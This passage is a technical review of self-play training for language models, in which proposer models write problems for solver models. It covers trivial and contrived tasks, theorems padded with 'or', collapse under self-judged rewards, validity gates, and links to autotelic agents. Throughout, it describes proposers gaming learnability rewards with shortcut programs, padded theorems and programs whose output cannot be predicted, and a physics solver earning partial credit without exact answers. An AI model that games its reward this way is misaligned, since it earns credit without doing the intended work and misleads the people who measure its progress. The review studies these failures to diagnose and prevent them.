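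With these changes, the 4B model's mathematics average rose in every iteration, from 48.98 after the first to 52.59 after the fifth. R-Zero's average had fallen to 42.9 by then. R-Diverse scored 49.62 without the stored questions, which supply both the penalty and the old training questions, and 50.50 with the stored questions but without the comparison of methods. Either change alone seems to prevent most of the decline, although each score appears to come from a single run.

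R-Diverse still takes its labels from the solver's votes, so its results give better evidence than the audits do that repetition contributes more to R-Zero's decline than wrong labels do. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Li and colleagues don't report whether more varied questions also made the votes more accurate.

SOAR's experiments showed that a proposer trained for learnability can lose most of its variety when nothing else encourages it. Zhao and colleagues found that variety increased in Absolute Zero, whose proposer sees earlier tasks. As training went on, new programs differed more from the examples in the prompt, and the answers became more varied. They also tried drawing the examples mainly from recent tasks and mention a "potential collapse", but give no figures for it.

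### Trivial tasks in Absolute Zero

A task that the solver always gets right earns the proposer nothing, so a learnability reward should be better at removing trivial tasks than any other kind of bad task. The main report of them comes from a version of Absolute Zero that Zhao and colleagues abandoned. They wanted programs to become harder by building on one another, so about half of the time they instructed the proposer to write a new program *f* that used between one and three earlier ones. The proposer often wrote something like this:

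```python
def f(s):
    return g(s)        # g is a program from earlier in the run
```

If `g` turns `"planet"` into `"nplaet"`, `f` does the same. The system rejected programs that didn't use every earlier program supplied, but `f` uses `g`, so it passes.

The reward doesn't discourage the shortcut either. If the solver can trace `g` correctly half the time, it will probably do about as well on `f`. The proposer will then earn about as much as it did for `g`, even though the new task, which may still be hard, adds nothing to the old one.

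Zhao and colleagues suggest running both functions and penalising the proposer when the outputs match, but they leave this to future work. They don't say how often the proposer took the shortcut, so it is the least well documented of the four kinds of drift. The shortcut also arose only under an instruction that the final system doesn't use.

Zhao and colleagues also noticed that some tasks became too easy because the programs defined variables outside the main function that revealed information about the answer. When they removed these variables automatically, the solver's performance on its self-written tasks dropped noticeably, so they kept the variables. They suggest that the solver may still learn something by reasoning toward an answer it can already see, or that the proposer may not have learned properly from rewards for programs that the system altered after the proposer wrote them.

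One of their published examples is contrived instead. The proposer describes the problem as requiring deep algorithmic reasoning, then writes a long program that is supposed to rebuild a matrix from a jumbled list. The program's output depends only on the length of the list, so any list of 20 items is a correct answer for the output given. The comments in the code describe a further step, such as testing for prime numbers, that the program doesn't carry out.

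This example doesn't seem to reflect a strong general tendency. On a measure that adds at least one point for each loop or condition, the proposer's programs were on average only 0.27 points more complex than the solver's for the same tasks.

### Theorems padded with "or"

The best evidence of contrived problems comes from theorem proving. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that most earlier runs were too short for this fault to appear. They trained DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which writes proofs in Lean, for 200 rounds on a fixed set of 3,323 theorem statements. They built the set from ordinary mathematics problems that software had translated into Lean, leaving out statements that were easy or that they could identify as false.

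Their system, Self-Guided Self-Play, uses three copies of the model. The solver attempts every target theorem eight times per round. For each target that the solver has never proved, the proposer, which Bailey and colleagues call the Conjecturer, reads the statement and writes a simpler theorem that might help. The solver attempts the new theorem eight times too, and Lean checks the proofs. The third copy, the Guide, compares the new theorem with its target and gives it a score:

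Guide score = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

Relevance runs from 0 to 5 and the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the theorem has unnecessary premises and 0 otherwise. If the complexity is 3 or 4, the whole score is 0.

The proposer's reward is the Guide score multiplied by 1 − *s*, where *s* is the solve rate. The reward is 0 if the solver never succeeds or if *s* is among the highest 30% in the round.

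Suppose the Guide rates a theorem 4 for relevance and 1 for complexity and finds no unnecessary premises. The theorem's score is 6. If the solver proves it in two of its eight attempts, the reward is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5, out of a maximum of 7. A theorem with the same solve rate earns nothing if its conclusion joins unrelated alternatives.

When Bailey and colleagues left the Guide out of the reward, the share of new theorems with an "or" in the conclusion rose from under 10%, the rate among the targets, to over 80%. In the text, they report a final share close to 100%. The conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the average length of those in the target set.

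Near the end of training, the proposer wrote two theorems for the same target, one with the Guide and one without. The theorem written with the Guide assumed an order for some side lengths, which is a natural first step toward proving the target case by case. The other was a convoluted list of alternatives.

The proposer probably adds "or" clauses because they can make a theorem longer and harder to prove without making it impossible. For example, any real numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a* ≤ *b* or *b* ≤ *c* or *c* ≤ *a*, because otherwise *a* would be greater than itself. This statement stays true if the proposer adds another alternative, even a false one. The solver has to work out which alternatives to use, so it succeeds on some attempts and fails on others, and the difficulty reward is highest for theorems that it rarely proves.

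This is the most reliable count of any kind of drift, because a program can look for "or" in a Lean statement without judging the statement's quality. The Guide's success in preventing the drift is less surprising given how Bailey and colleagues developed its instructions. During a long test run, they read the generated theorems, identified flaws and told the Guide to mark down theorems that had them. The final instructions specifically tell the Guide to give high complexity ratings to conclusions with several unrelated "or" clauses.

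### What contrived theorems cost the solver

To estimate how many targets each version would eventually prove, Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of targets proved so far:

*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid / *C*)^*B*)

Here *C* is the number of attempts and other outputs that the models have generated, *R*₀ is the initial share, and *A* is the ceiling that the curve approaches. *C*mid and *B* set when the curve rises and how steeply. The comparison with plain reinforcement learning trains the solver on the targets alone:

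| Version | Proposer sees the target | Proposer trains | Guide | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | yes | yes | yes | ceiling of 67.1% |
| No Guide | yes | yes | no | ceiling of 65.5% |
| Frozen proposer | yes | no | no | below both, but above plain reinforcement learning |
| No target shown | no | yes | no | no better than plain reinforcement learning |

The ceilings with and without the Guide differ by 1.6 points. When Bailey and colleagues refitted the full system's curve to 100 random halves of its data, the ceiling had a standard deviation of 1.1 points. If the curve without the Guide is equally uncertain and the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the difference is about 1.6 points, as large as the difference. Leaving out the last 30% of the full system's data also moved its ceiling by 1.6 points.

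The observed results are better evidence than the extrapolation. The full system had proved more targets than the version without the Guide at every point in training. The Guide probably helps by a fairly small amount, but there seems to have been only one run of each system, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Showing the proposer a target made a bigger difference. The version without targets also lacked the Guide, so it should be compared with the version that lacked only the Guide, which clearly beat plain reinforcement learning. The proposer that saw no targets wrote plenty of theorems of suitable difficulty, but they didn't help the solver prove any more targets. A learnability reward gives the two proposers' theorems the same score if their solve rates are the same.

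The frozen proposer couldn't drift, because its parameters never changed. It fell behind because the solver gradually mastered the kinds of theorem it wrote, leaving fewer in each round that were worth training on. The trained proposer without the Guide did better, even though most of its later theorems were contrived. Lean still checked every proof, so the solver wasted practice on these theorems but learned nothing false from them.

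The full system had a ceiling 7% higher than that of plain reinforcement learning, and it proved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that plain reinforcement learning never proved. The second figure somewhat overstates the system's advantage, because it leaves out every target that plain reinforcement learning did prove, and because the full system generated 8 million outputs, compared with 4 million for the other method.

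### When the solver stops varying its answers

A run can also stall because of the solver. Bailey and colleagues repeated the experiment with CISPO, an algorithm that, like GRPO, compares each attempt with others on the same problem. The solver soon became nearly deterministic, writing almost the same proof each time it attempted a given theorem.

Suppose the solver writes its preferred proof 98% of the time. All eight attempts will then be the same proof in 85% of cases (0.98⁸ ≈ 0.85). The solve rate in those cases is 1 or 0, depending on whether the proof is correct, and the proposer earns nothing either way. With almost no theorems earning a reward, the proposer can't learn which ones would be useful. In the experiment, solve rates clustered at 0 and 1, the proposer failed to improve, and the fitted ceiling was essentially the same as for CISPO without a proposer.

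The main experiments used a simpler method, which trains the solver only on correct proofs of problems that it solves in at most half of its attempts. Once the solver can usually prove a theorem, training therefore stops making its most common proof more likely. With this method, the solver's outputs stayed varied as long as the proposer kept supplying new theorems. When the solver trained on the targets alone, its outputs still became less varied, though more slowly than with CISPO.

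Bailey and colleagues think that new theorems keep the solver's attempts varied, and that varied attempts in turn give the proposer solve rates between 0 and 1 to learn from. They don't rule out CISPO and similar algorithms, but they say these would need something extra to preserve variety, such as a penalty like R-Zero's for moving too far from the original model.

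## Experiments on checking problems before training on them

R-Zero wrote questions with no answer from its first iteration. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested how much harm invalid problems do by removing the validity gate, the check that keeps them out of the training pool. Every Python run without the gate failed. They conclude that self-play's stability depends on the gate rather than the reward, a stronger claim than their experiments can support.

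### The same training with and without a gate

Pu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for up to 700 steps, using one model as both proposer and solver. As in Absolute Zero's deduction tasks, the proposer writes a Python function and an input, and the solver predicts the output. The gate admits a program only if it runs and gives the same output twice. With the gate off, anything the system can parse goes into the pool.

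The experiments also varied how each role earned its reward. A solver with a verified reward earns 1 when its answer matches the interpreter's output. A self-judged solver earns the fraction of its 16 rollouts that gave the same answer, so an answer that appears nine times earns 9/16 whether or not it is correct.

The proposer's reward is one minus the solve rate over eight new attempts. The verified version uses the interpreter's output as the answer key, while the self-judged version uses the output the proposer claimed when it wrote the program, so the proposer can be rewarded for its own mistakes. If a function returns 7 and the proposer claims 8, a solver that always answers 7 has a measured solve rate of zero, and the proposer gets the maximum reward.

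Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a small language with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. The expression `ITE(GT(x, y), SUB(x, y), ABS(x))` means *x* − *y* if *x* is greater than *y*, and the absolute value of *x* otherwise, so it gives 3 when *x* is −3 and *y* is 2. An expression in this language can't have two different results, but it can fail, for example by dividing by zero. The gate rejects any expression that fails for some *x* and *y* between −2 and 2.

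The table gives the share of test problems that the solver answered correctly after training:

| Gate | Solver's reward | Proposer's reward | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| on | verified | verified | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| on | self-judged | verified | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| on | self-judged | self-judged | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| off | verified | verified | 0.002 | 0.50 |
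| off | verified | self-judged | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| off | self-judged | verified | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| off | self-judged | self-judged | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On Python, the gate made far more difference than either reward. A solver trained without the interpreter's answers still reached 0.67 with the gate on, while a solver graded by the interpreter fell to almost zero with the gate off. Accuracy on predicting inputs and writing code followed the same pattern. Pu and colleagues report no repeat runs, but four failures out of four are unlikely to be due to chance.

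The small-language test had 150 expressions, so each score has a standard error of about 0.04. The gated runs' gains of 0.07 to 0.10 are therefore only moderate evidence of learning. The falls to 0.38 and 0.18 are much too large to be sampling error.

### Programs without a settled output

A verified reward fails when the verifier's answer is arbitrary. According to Pu and colleagues, the ungated proposer wrote programs whose output depended on hash order, on how Python displays decimals, or on side effects. A side effect is a change that a program makes outside its own calculation, as here:

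```python
seen = []

def f(x):
    seen.append(x)
    return len(seen)
```

A function that counts its own calls returns 1 the first time and 2 the second. A solver that reasons correctly will answer 1, and the system will mark it wrong if the interpreter has already called the function. A check that calls the function twice in one Python session catches this program but misses one that depends on hash order, as in Absolute Zero. Starting a new session for each run handles both, because the counter always returns 1 and the hash-dependent program often gives two different outputs.

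Decimals fit the explanation less well. Python displays 0.1 + 0.2 as 0.30000000000000004 every time, so a program that returns this sum passes the gate. If such programs do serious harm, that harm should also appear in the gated runs.

Arbitrary answers are also a better explanation for a solver that stops improving than for one that gets worse. If none of the solver's 16 rollouts matches the answer key, they all earn zero and GRPO leaves the model unchanged. Yet accuracy fell from 0.14 to below 0.01, so something must have pushed the model away from correct answers. Training the proposer may have done this, since it changes the same weights. The proposer earns the most reward for tasks that the solver never gets right, and an easy way to create such a task is to write a program with an unpredictable output.

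The best evidence that unsettled outputs are at least part of the cause comes from the runs in the small language. Those runs had the same shared weights and proposer reward, but solvers with a verified reward stayed close to where they started without the gate, at 0.50 and 0.58.

### A solver that learns to agree with itself

Self-judged solvers failed without the gate even in the small language, so they can fail when outputs are unambiguous. Suppose nine of the 16 rollouts give one answer and the other seven all give different ones. The nine earn 0.56 each and the rest earn 0.06, which gives them advantages of +0.88 and −1.13. The update makes the common answer more common, whether or not it is correct. Once all 16 agree, every rollout earns 1 and the advantages are zero, so the reward can't move the solver to a different answer.

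Pu and colleagues tracked this by subtracting the solver's accuracy from its agreement reward. In both ungated Python runs with a self-judged solver, the difference reached about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps, meaning the solver nearly always agreed with itself and was nearly always wrong.

If the solver simply settled on its own most common answer to each question, it would keep the correct answers that were already in the majority, and accuracy would not fall to zero. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers an explanation based on the parameters that questions share. Some parameters affect one question, while others shift every answer in the same direction, for example toward a particular number. With *N* questions, each question's own parameters receive only 1/*N* of the training signal, but the shared ones receive a contribution from every question. Adding questions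 therefore slows the solver in settling on an answer to each one and gives the shared shift more time to grow.

In Ding's simulations of questions with two possible answers, all the answers collapse into one when

λ²*NG* > 2.6 (approximately)

where λ is the strength of the shared push and *G* is larger when the solver is less certain at the start. If the solver initially prefers one answer 62% of the time, *G* is about 0.51. With λ = 0.1, collapse then begins at about 500 questions, and with λ = 0.2 at about 130.

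The shared push grows only while questions are undecided, which with three votes per question means that the preferred answer has less than about 79% of the probability. A learnability reward encourages the proposer to write such questions, so it may make this kind of collapse more likely, although Ding's model has no proposer. Ding also trained a small Transformer, the type of network used in language models, and found that removing the shared direction prevented the collapse and restoring it brought the collapse back.

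Pu and colleagues also found a result that is harder to explain. With a self-judged solver and no gate, the Python run collapsed in fewer steps when the proposer had a verified reward. They suggest that such a proposer writes cleaner, better-structured programs, and that the solver's attempts agree soonest on programs like these. If so, a more reliable proposer would speed up the solver's failure, because the solver's own reward still does not depend on the correct answer.

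This is plausible, but Pu and colleagues argue elsewhere in the same paper that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous tasks. The gated runs trained on programs with repeatable outputs and did well, so such programs can't be harmful in themselves. In the small language, the run with the verified proposer also ended higher, at 0.38 versus 0.18. The difference in speed is between two single runs, so it may not mean much.

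### Letting some invalid programs through

Pu and colleagues then had the gate admit each invalid Python program with a fixed probability, which they varied from 0 to 100%. Both rewards remained self-judged. Accuracy on output prediction was 0.674 when the gate admitted no invalid programs, 0.668 at a probability of 5%, and 0.651 at 20%, but only 0.004 at 40%.

Signs of trouble appeared during training at much lower leak rates. The gap between agreement and accuracy rose from 0.16 with no leak to 0.44 with a 5% leak, when test accuracy had barely changed. At a 40% leak, the solver could no longer do the task it was training on, but it still scored 0.329 on a broader test that mixed several kinds of task, slightly above its starting score of 0.313.

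The leak rate is the percentage of invalid programs that get into the pool. If a quarter of the proposer's programs are invalid, a 40% leak rate makes 12% of the pool invalid, and if three quarters are invalid, the figure is 55%. The point of collapse between 20% and 40% therefore depends on how often this proposer writes invalid programs, and another system could collapse at a different leak rate.

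In another run, Pu and colleagues kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then introduced a 5% leak. At step 500, accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 under the strict gate. They conclude that relaxing the gate doesn't help even after training has settled. But the same leak had lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point when it was present from the start. It would be odd for a leak to do more damage by starting later, so the results may vary a lot from run to run.

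Solvers that train on a fixed set of problems seem to tolerate more errors. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced some of the correct answers in a set of 2,048 problems with the model's own most common wrong answers. In most settings, corrupting up to 30% of the answers made little difference. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% corrupted, although Llama models did worse when 50% or more were corrupted.

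Pu and colleagues attribute self-play's lower tolerance to feedback, because invalid programs change what the proposer writes next. Feedback may well contribute, but the two experiments also differ in their rewards. Rahman and colleagues' solver was marked against a partly correct answer key, while the solver in the leak experiment was marked only against its own answers. A leak experiment with a verified solver would separate the two explanations.

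### Whether the gate is enough

Whether a strict gate keeps training stable under any reward depends on how long training lasts. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) rewarded Qwen3-1.7B-Base for matching its own majority answer on about 17,000 existing mathematics problems with known answers. Although there was no proposer to corrupt the problems, accuracy rose and then fell in nearly every setting. With the most stable settings they found, the collapse came after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

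Four passes amount to about 68,000 problem presentations, whereas Pu and colleagues' solver received eight problems per step, or at most 5,600 in 700 steps. Their gated runs may have ended before the same decline began. The decline may also happen more easily in mathematics than in predicting a program's output, if the majority answer is wrong more often in mathematics.

Other experiments by He and colleagues support the same conclusion. Over 600 steps, training was stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. Ding set out to explain why the number of problems matters. Training on 32 problems raised scores on other mathematics tests even when the majority answer was wrong for nearly all 32. The validity of the problems therefore isn't enough to predict whether a self-judged solver will improve.

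Rahman and colleagues saw a similar decline in science, where Qwen2.5-3B improved under majority voting and then, after 500 steps, collapsed toward a single output. The starting model matters too, since Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra training on mathematics, improved in both subjects.

Even when a problem has been checked, its reward can give credit for bad answers. *PhysEvolve* (2026) studied a basic form of self-play that used a physics simulator as the verifier and gave partial credit for answers close to the correct one. When the solver had to predict what would happen next, its average reward was 0.373 over 100 rounds, although it didn't give a single exact answer. In 746 cases it gave an initial velocity of zero, as if the object had started at rest. On questions about a physical parameter, it often chose the middle of the available values, and its average reward was 0.787 even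 though fewer than 7% of its answers were exactly right. Checking the problems more strictly wouldn't have helped, because the fault was in how the answers were scored.

Pu and colleagues also claim that no reward is enough without a gate, but they tested only a narrow range of rewards. Every proposer in their experiments received a reward of one minus the solve rate, even for tasks that the solver never got right. Absolute Zero gives no reward for those tasks and deducts a point for a program that fails its checks. The seven versions don't include the obvious experiment of admitting invalid programs but keeping that deduction, which would give the proposer a reason to stop writing them.

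SOAR is a partial counterexample. It did not check problems before training on them, and only about a third of its proposer's answers were correct, but its progress reward still produced questions that helped solvers. It also trained those solvers on hard problems with reliable answers, which provided an outside check during training.

The gated Python runs may also have filtered programs by difficulty. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's programs entered the pool, and the share stayed about as low when the gate let through up to 20% of invalid programs. Pu and colleagues attribute this to a limited range of suitable difficulty, not to the validity check. If so, the runs' stability may not come from the validity check alone.

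Still, the practical advice is sound for systems like Absolute Zero, because running a program twice takes little compute and none of the leaks improved the results. The experiments cover one model with four billion parameters and two kinds of prediction task, so they can't show how much a gate would help with mathematics in plain English. R-Zero has no interpreter to build a gate with.

### Answers from documents

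When no program can check a question, a document can supply the answer. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gave the proposer a passage from a collection of 20,000 documents and had it write a question whose answer appears in the text. One model plays both roles, but the solver sees only the question, so it may lack information that the proposer has.

One passage gives the sizes of the Sun and Moon and the distance from the Earth to the Sun. At step 50, the proposer wrote a question asking for the Moon's diameter, which the passage states. At step 480, it wrote a problem about an invented planet whose moon exactly covers its star during an eclipse. The solver has to set up a proportion to find the distance to the star, and the answer is the Earth's distance from the Sun, 149,600,000 km, which the passage also gives.

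The document makes the number reliable, but it doesn't guarantee that the number answers the question. That depends on the proposer's reasoning, which nothing in the system checks directly. SPICE counts a question as valid if it has the right format and can be parsed. The proposer's reward is a weak second check, because it is highest when half of the solver's eight attempts match the answer. The reward is 0.82 for two matches and 0.04 for none, so a question with an obviously wrong answer gets little reward.

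SPICE raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on tests of mathematics and general reasoning from 35.8% to 43.9% with the documents and to 40.7% without them, so the documents account for about two fifths of the gain.

The proposer's reward made at least as much difference. Liu, Jin and colleagues kept the documents and tried four rewards:

| Proposer's reward | Mathematics | General reasoning | Overall |
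|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero's | 48.2 | 30.8 | 40.7 |
| Full reward for any mixed result | 48.6 | 31.6 | 41.4 |
| R-Zero's | 50.0 | 33.9 | 43.6 |
| SPICE's own | 50.6 | 35.0 | 44.9 |

Runs with the best and worst rewards differ by 4.2 points overall, although they use the same source of answers and the same format check. None of these runs is reported to have collapsed, so the comparison doesn't contradict Pu and colleagues on stability, but it shows that the choice of reward can matter a good deal once training is stable.

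A document also helps only if the proposer uses it. *SCOPE* (2026), which trains a proposer and solver on open-ended tasks, found that without SCOPE's gates, the proposer wrote generic tasks unrelated to the source document because these earned reward more easily.

### A small set of human questions

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving Language Models with Minimal Human Supervision*, added human-written questions to R-Zero and called the result R-Few. They used about 2,300 or 11,600 questions, 1% or 5% of a collection of 232,000. The proposer sees zero to five of these as examples before writing a question. The solver trains on a mixture of human-written and generated questions of medium difficulty.

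The table gives averages over nine tests, five of them in mathematics:

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% of the human questions | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% of the human questions | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner, all the human questions | 54.3 | 56.0 |

On the larger model, 5% of the collection was enough to match a system trained on all of it, while the smaller model remained 3.6 points behind. The human questions gave the proposer something to imitate and the solver thousands of problems with reliable answers. Yu and colleagues don't test either use on its own, so these scores don't show how the questions helped.

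Their measurements of the generated questions are better evidence that the human examples restrained the proposer. In R-Zero, a measure of variety based on pairs of neighbouring words fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps. It then rose, but only as the questions became extremely long, and longer questions contain more distinct word pairs regardless of content. With human examples in the prompt, both length and variety stayed steady. Questions became harder in both systems, but Yu and colleagues attribute the increase in difficulty in R-Zero mainly to length.

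Training the proposer with its reward still improved results with the examples. Without this training, the 8B model's average fell from 71.0 to 68.0 in mathematics and from 38.9 to 37.4 in general reasoning.

### Valid problems that teach little

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, propose a stricter requirement than validity. Self-play should keep producing data from which the current model can learn something new. They measure this with a quantity called epiplexity, which starts from the shortest complete description of the data:

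description length = |*P*| + *H*

Here |*P*| is the length of a model *P* that captures patterns in the data, and *H* is the number of bits needed to record what the model fails to predict. Epiplexity, or learnable information, is the length of the model that minimizes the sum of the two, among the models that a learner of a given size and computing budget could use. The remaining *H* is noise for that learner.

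In practice, they estimate epiplexity by adding up how much training lowers the model's loss on each token. A token whose loss is four bits when it first appears in training and one bit afterwards contributes three bits. A fair coin flip has a loss of one bit both times, so it contributes nothing unless the model has memorised it. Like measured learning progress, this estimate avoids the noisy-TV problem. A trivial program also contributes little, because the model can predict it from the start.

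Liu, Qi and colleagues measured the learnable information in the kinds of tasks used in Absolute Zero. Tasks that required the solver to write a program contained much more of it than tasks about inputs or outputs. For the same tasks, the amount rose and then fell as solver size increased. During continued self-play, the amount fluctuated sharply instead of rising.

They argue that lasting improvement needs three conditions. Writing and checking problems must stay easier than solving them, and the solver's gains must be passed back to the other roles. The model's size or thinking time must grow as the material becomes richer. The system must also look for outside information that suits its current ability, which a fixed collection of documents doesn't provide. They ran small experiments to diagnose the problem, but didn't test this solution by building a system that meets the conditions.

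Liu, Qi and colleagues acknowledge that learnable information can be useless. Suppose a proposer writes hundreds of programs that all replace digits according to the same arbitrary table. The programs run, their outputs are repeatable, and the solver can learn the table, but knowing it won't help with anything else.

Such programs are valid, so a gate can't reject them for being invalid. In Bailey and colleagues' experiments, Lean checked every proof, but the proposer still drifted to theorems padded with "or" when only difficulty guided it. *CompassPlay* also notes that a verifier can establish that a solution is correct but not how much practice on the problem would help. Changing only the proposer's reward, with the same checks in place, improved *CompassPlay*'s coding results.

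In SPICE, the usefulness of the problems depended on the goal. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 40.3 in mathematics and 27.9 in general reasoning. These averages rose to 53.4 and 29.8 when the proposer used only mathematical documents, and to 44.4 and 37.0 when it used documents chosen for general reasoning. Yu and colleagues found the same pattern with human questions, which usually helped most in the subject they came from. In both systems, the proposer chose the individual problems, but people chose the material that determined which skills those problems would develop.

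## How the proposer compares with agents built to be autotelic

Researchers were building agents that set their own goals long before language models began writing problems for each other. Absolute Zero is autotelic by that field's loosest definition, because a single model sets the tasks and attempts them. R-Zero also meets that definition if its proposer and solver count as one agent. But neither system chooses tasks by how much it expects to learn from them, as some agents built to be autotelic do.

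### From flow to agents with goals of their own

The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi called an activity autotelic if people do it for its own sake. The word joins the Greek *auto*, self, and *telos*, goal. According to Steels, in *The Architecture of Flow*, Csikszentmihalyi studied painters, rock climbers, surgeons and others who were deeply involved in complex activities, often for no money or status. Such activities often produce flow, an enjoyable state of concentration in which people lose their sense of time and stop worrying about whether the activity will bring a reward.

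Flow depends on a match between the challenge of an activity and the person's skill. Too much challenge causes anxiety, and too little causes boredom. Practice raises skill, so the match never lasts, and a climber who wants the experience again has to find a harder climb.

Steels, an AI researcher, turned this into a design for artificial agents. The agent tracks its own skill and the challenge of each situation, and it can raise or lower the challenge. It chooses actions based on both their usefulness and how well the challenge matches its skill. It must also occasionally disturb its own settings, or it may settle at a comfortable level and miss a higher one. In simulations of how language emerges (Steels, 2003), agents that balanced challenge and skill moved toward greater complexity without an experimenter introducing words first and constructions later.

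A learnability reward resembles this design because the solve rate also compares challenge with skill. It falls when the tasks get harder and rises when the solver improves. But the solve rate measures only challenge relative to skill, whereas Steels's agent also compares each of them with its own long-term average, so it distinguishes high challenge with high skill, which counts as the best experience, from low challenge with low skill, which counts as apathy. A strong solver that gets hard problems right half the time has the same solve rate as a weak solver that gets easy problems right half the time. R-Zero's proposer can therefore keep earning the same reward while the solver gets worse, provided the problems get easier at the same rate.

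The technical definition of "autotelic" comes from a survey by Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. They call agents autotelic if they are intrinsically motivated to represent, generate, pursue and master their own goals. They define a goal as a representation, such as a sentence or a set of coordinates, together with a function that measures whether the agent has achieved it.

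An agent can learn how to represent goals, which goals are possible, which to practise and how to recognise success. Colas and colleagues require only that an autotelic agent choose which goals to practise, and designers may supply the rest. *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (Teodorescu and Yuan, 2022) similarly describes agents that choose which goal to pursue in an environment without rewards.

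### What makes a goal interesting

These definitions don't specify why an agent should prefer one goal to another. Psychologists have proposed several explanations for people's preferences. Daniel Berlyne, who studied curiosity in the mid-twentieth century, argued that people prefer moderate novelty, complexity or incongruity, because too little bores them and too much puts them off.

More recently, Paul Silvia has argued that interest requires both novelty and a sense of being able to cope with it. A proof in unusual notation may be new to both a schoolchild and a mathematician, but the mathematician is more likely to find it interesting because only the mathematician expects to follow it.

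In Silvia's terms, a learnability reward accounts for coping but not novelty. Absolute Zero gives no reward for tasks the solver never solves, but it gives familiar and new kinds of task the same reward if their solve rates are equal. Novelty has to come from elsewhere, such as the earlier tasks in Absolute Zero's prompt or R-Zero's repetition penalty. Both systems did clearly worse without these additions, so leaving out novelty is a practical weakness as well as a difference from human psychology.

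The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that data are interesting while a learner is getting better at predicting them or compressing them into fewer bits. Suppose a learner first needs 1,000 bits to store a melody but only 400 after noticing its repeats, which is 600 bits of progress. Once the learner has found every pattern in the melody, it will keep needing 400 bits and will no longer be interesting. Random noise of the same length is never interesting, because it will always need 1,000 bits.

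Colas and colleagues trace the idea of motivating machines by learning progress to papers Schmidhuber published in 1991. *Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity* (Oudeyer, 2004) gave a robot a drive to maximise its learning progress. The robot first spent time in situations that were easy to learn, then moved on to harder ones, and avoided those where it could learn nothing. These early systems rewarded progress in prediction. From 2007, researchers also proposed rewarding progress in competence, meaning the ability to achieve goals.

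Berlyne's theory and flow theory both depend on how a task compares with the learner's current knowledge or ability. The solve rate does too, so a learnability reward approximates these two accounts of interest reasonably well, but Schmidhuber's poorly.

The two approaches can also work together. One agent in the survey by Colas and colleagues gives each goal the value

(1 − success rate) × learning progress

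The first factor equals Absolute Zero's reward for a task that the solver sometimes gets right. If the solver guesses a coin flip correctly half the time and never improves, the value is 0.5 × 0 = 0, whereas Absolute Zero's formula would give 0.5.

### Five tests for Absolute Zero and R-Zero

The definitions and theories together suggest five tests of whether a system is autotelic: it invents its own goals, chooses among them by expected progress, pursues them itself, drops them when progress stops, and needs no external reward.

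Both systems invent goals. Absolute Zero's proposer can write any program that passes the checks. In an abduction task, the solver has to find an input that gives a required output. The program also determines whether the solver has succeeded, so the proposer has written both parts of a goal as Colas and colleagues define it. R-Zero's proposer writes only the question, and the solver's vote determines what counts as success.

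Neither Absolute Zero nor R-Zero chooses tasks by how much progress it expects the solver to make. Absolute Zero's proposer writes each task without comparing it with alternatives, and the reward only makes similar tasks more or less likely in future. R-Zero selects from candidate questions based on how much the solver's answers agree.

Whether the systems pursue their own goals is harder to decide. In Absolute Zero, the same model writes the tasks and attempts them, so it passes in a straightforward sense. But the model works under a different prompt in each role, and each role has its own reward. Zhao and colleagues define the objective of the whole system as a sum:

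proposer's reward + λ × solver's reward

Here λ sets the relative weight of the solver's reward. If λ = 1 and a share *s* of attempts succeed, the proposer's and solver's rewards for a task that the solver sometimes gets right add up to (1 − *s*) + *s* = 1. For a task that it always gets right, the sum is also 1, from 0 + 1. An agent that maximised this sum would avoid impossible tasks but have no reason to prefer hard tasks to trivial ones. Absolute Zero favours difficult tasks only because it trains the proposer's output on the proposer's reward alone. In this respect, the system is more like two agents that share weights than one agent that sets itself a challenge and attempts it.

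R-Zero counts as autotelic only if the agent includes both models, because the proposer never attempts a problem during training and the solver never chooses one. Colas and colleagues allow this, pointing out that many existing systems become autotelic if the agent is defined to include the mechanism that picks its goals. They also list Sukhbaatar and colleagues' asymmetric self-play and *AMIGo* among the ways for an autotelic agent to choose goals, although both train a separate policy to set the goals.

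By that standard, R-Zero's two models together are autotelic. But the standard is very generous, because a teacher and pupil counted as one learner would also meet it. Performance doesn't settle what should count as one learner. The version of R-Zero in which one model played both roles fits the definition better but scored lower.

In both Absolute Zero and R-Zero, the proposer can still be rewarded after the solver has stopped learning. The reward falls to zero once the solver always succeeds, or in R-Zero once its answers always agree, but it continues if the solver gets stuck at a success rate of one half. Absolute Zero also cannot permanently drop a task that has become useless, because it may randomly draw the task from its buffer again. Every training step requires new tasks, whether or not there is anything left to gain from them.

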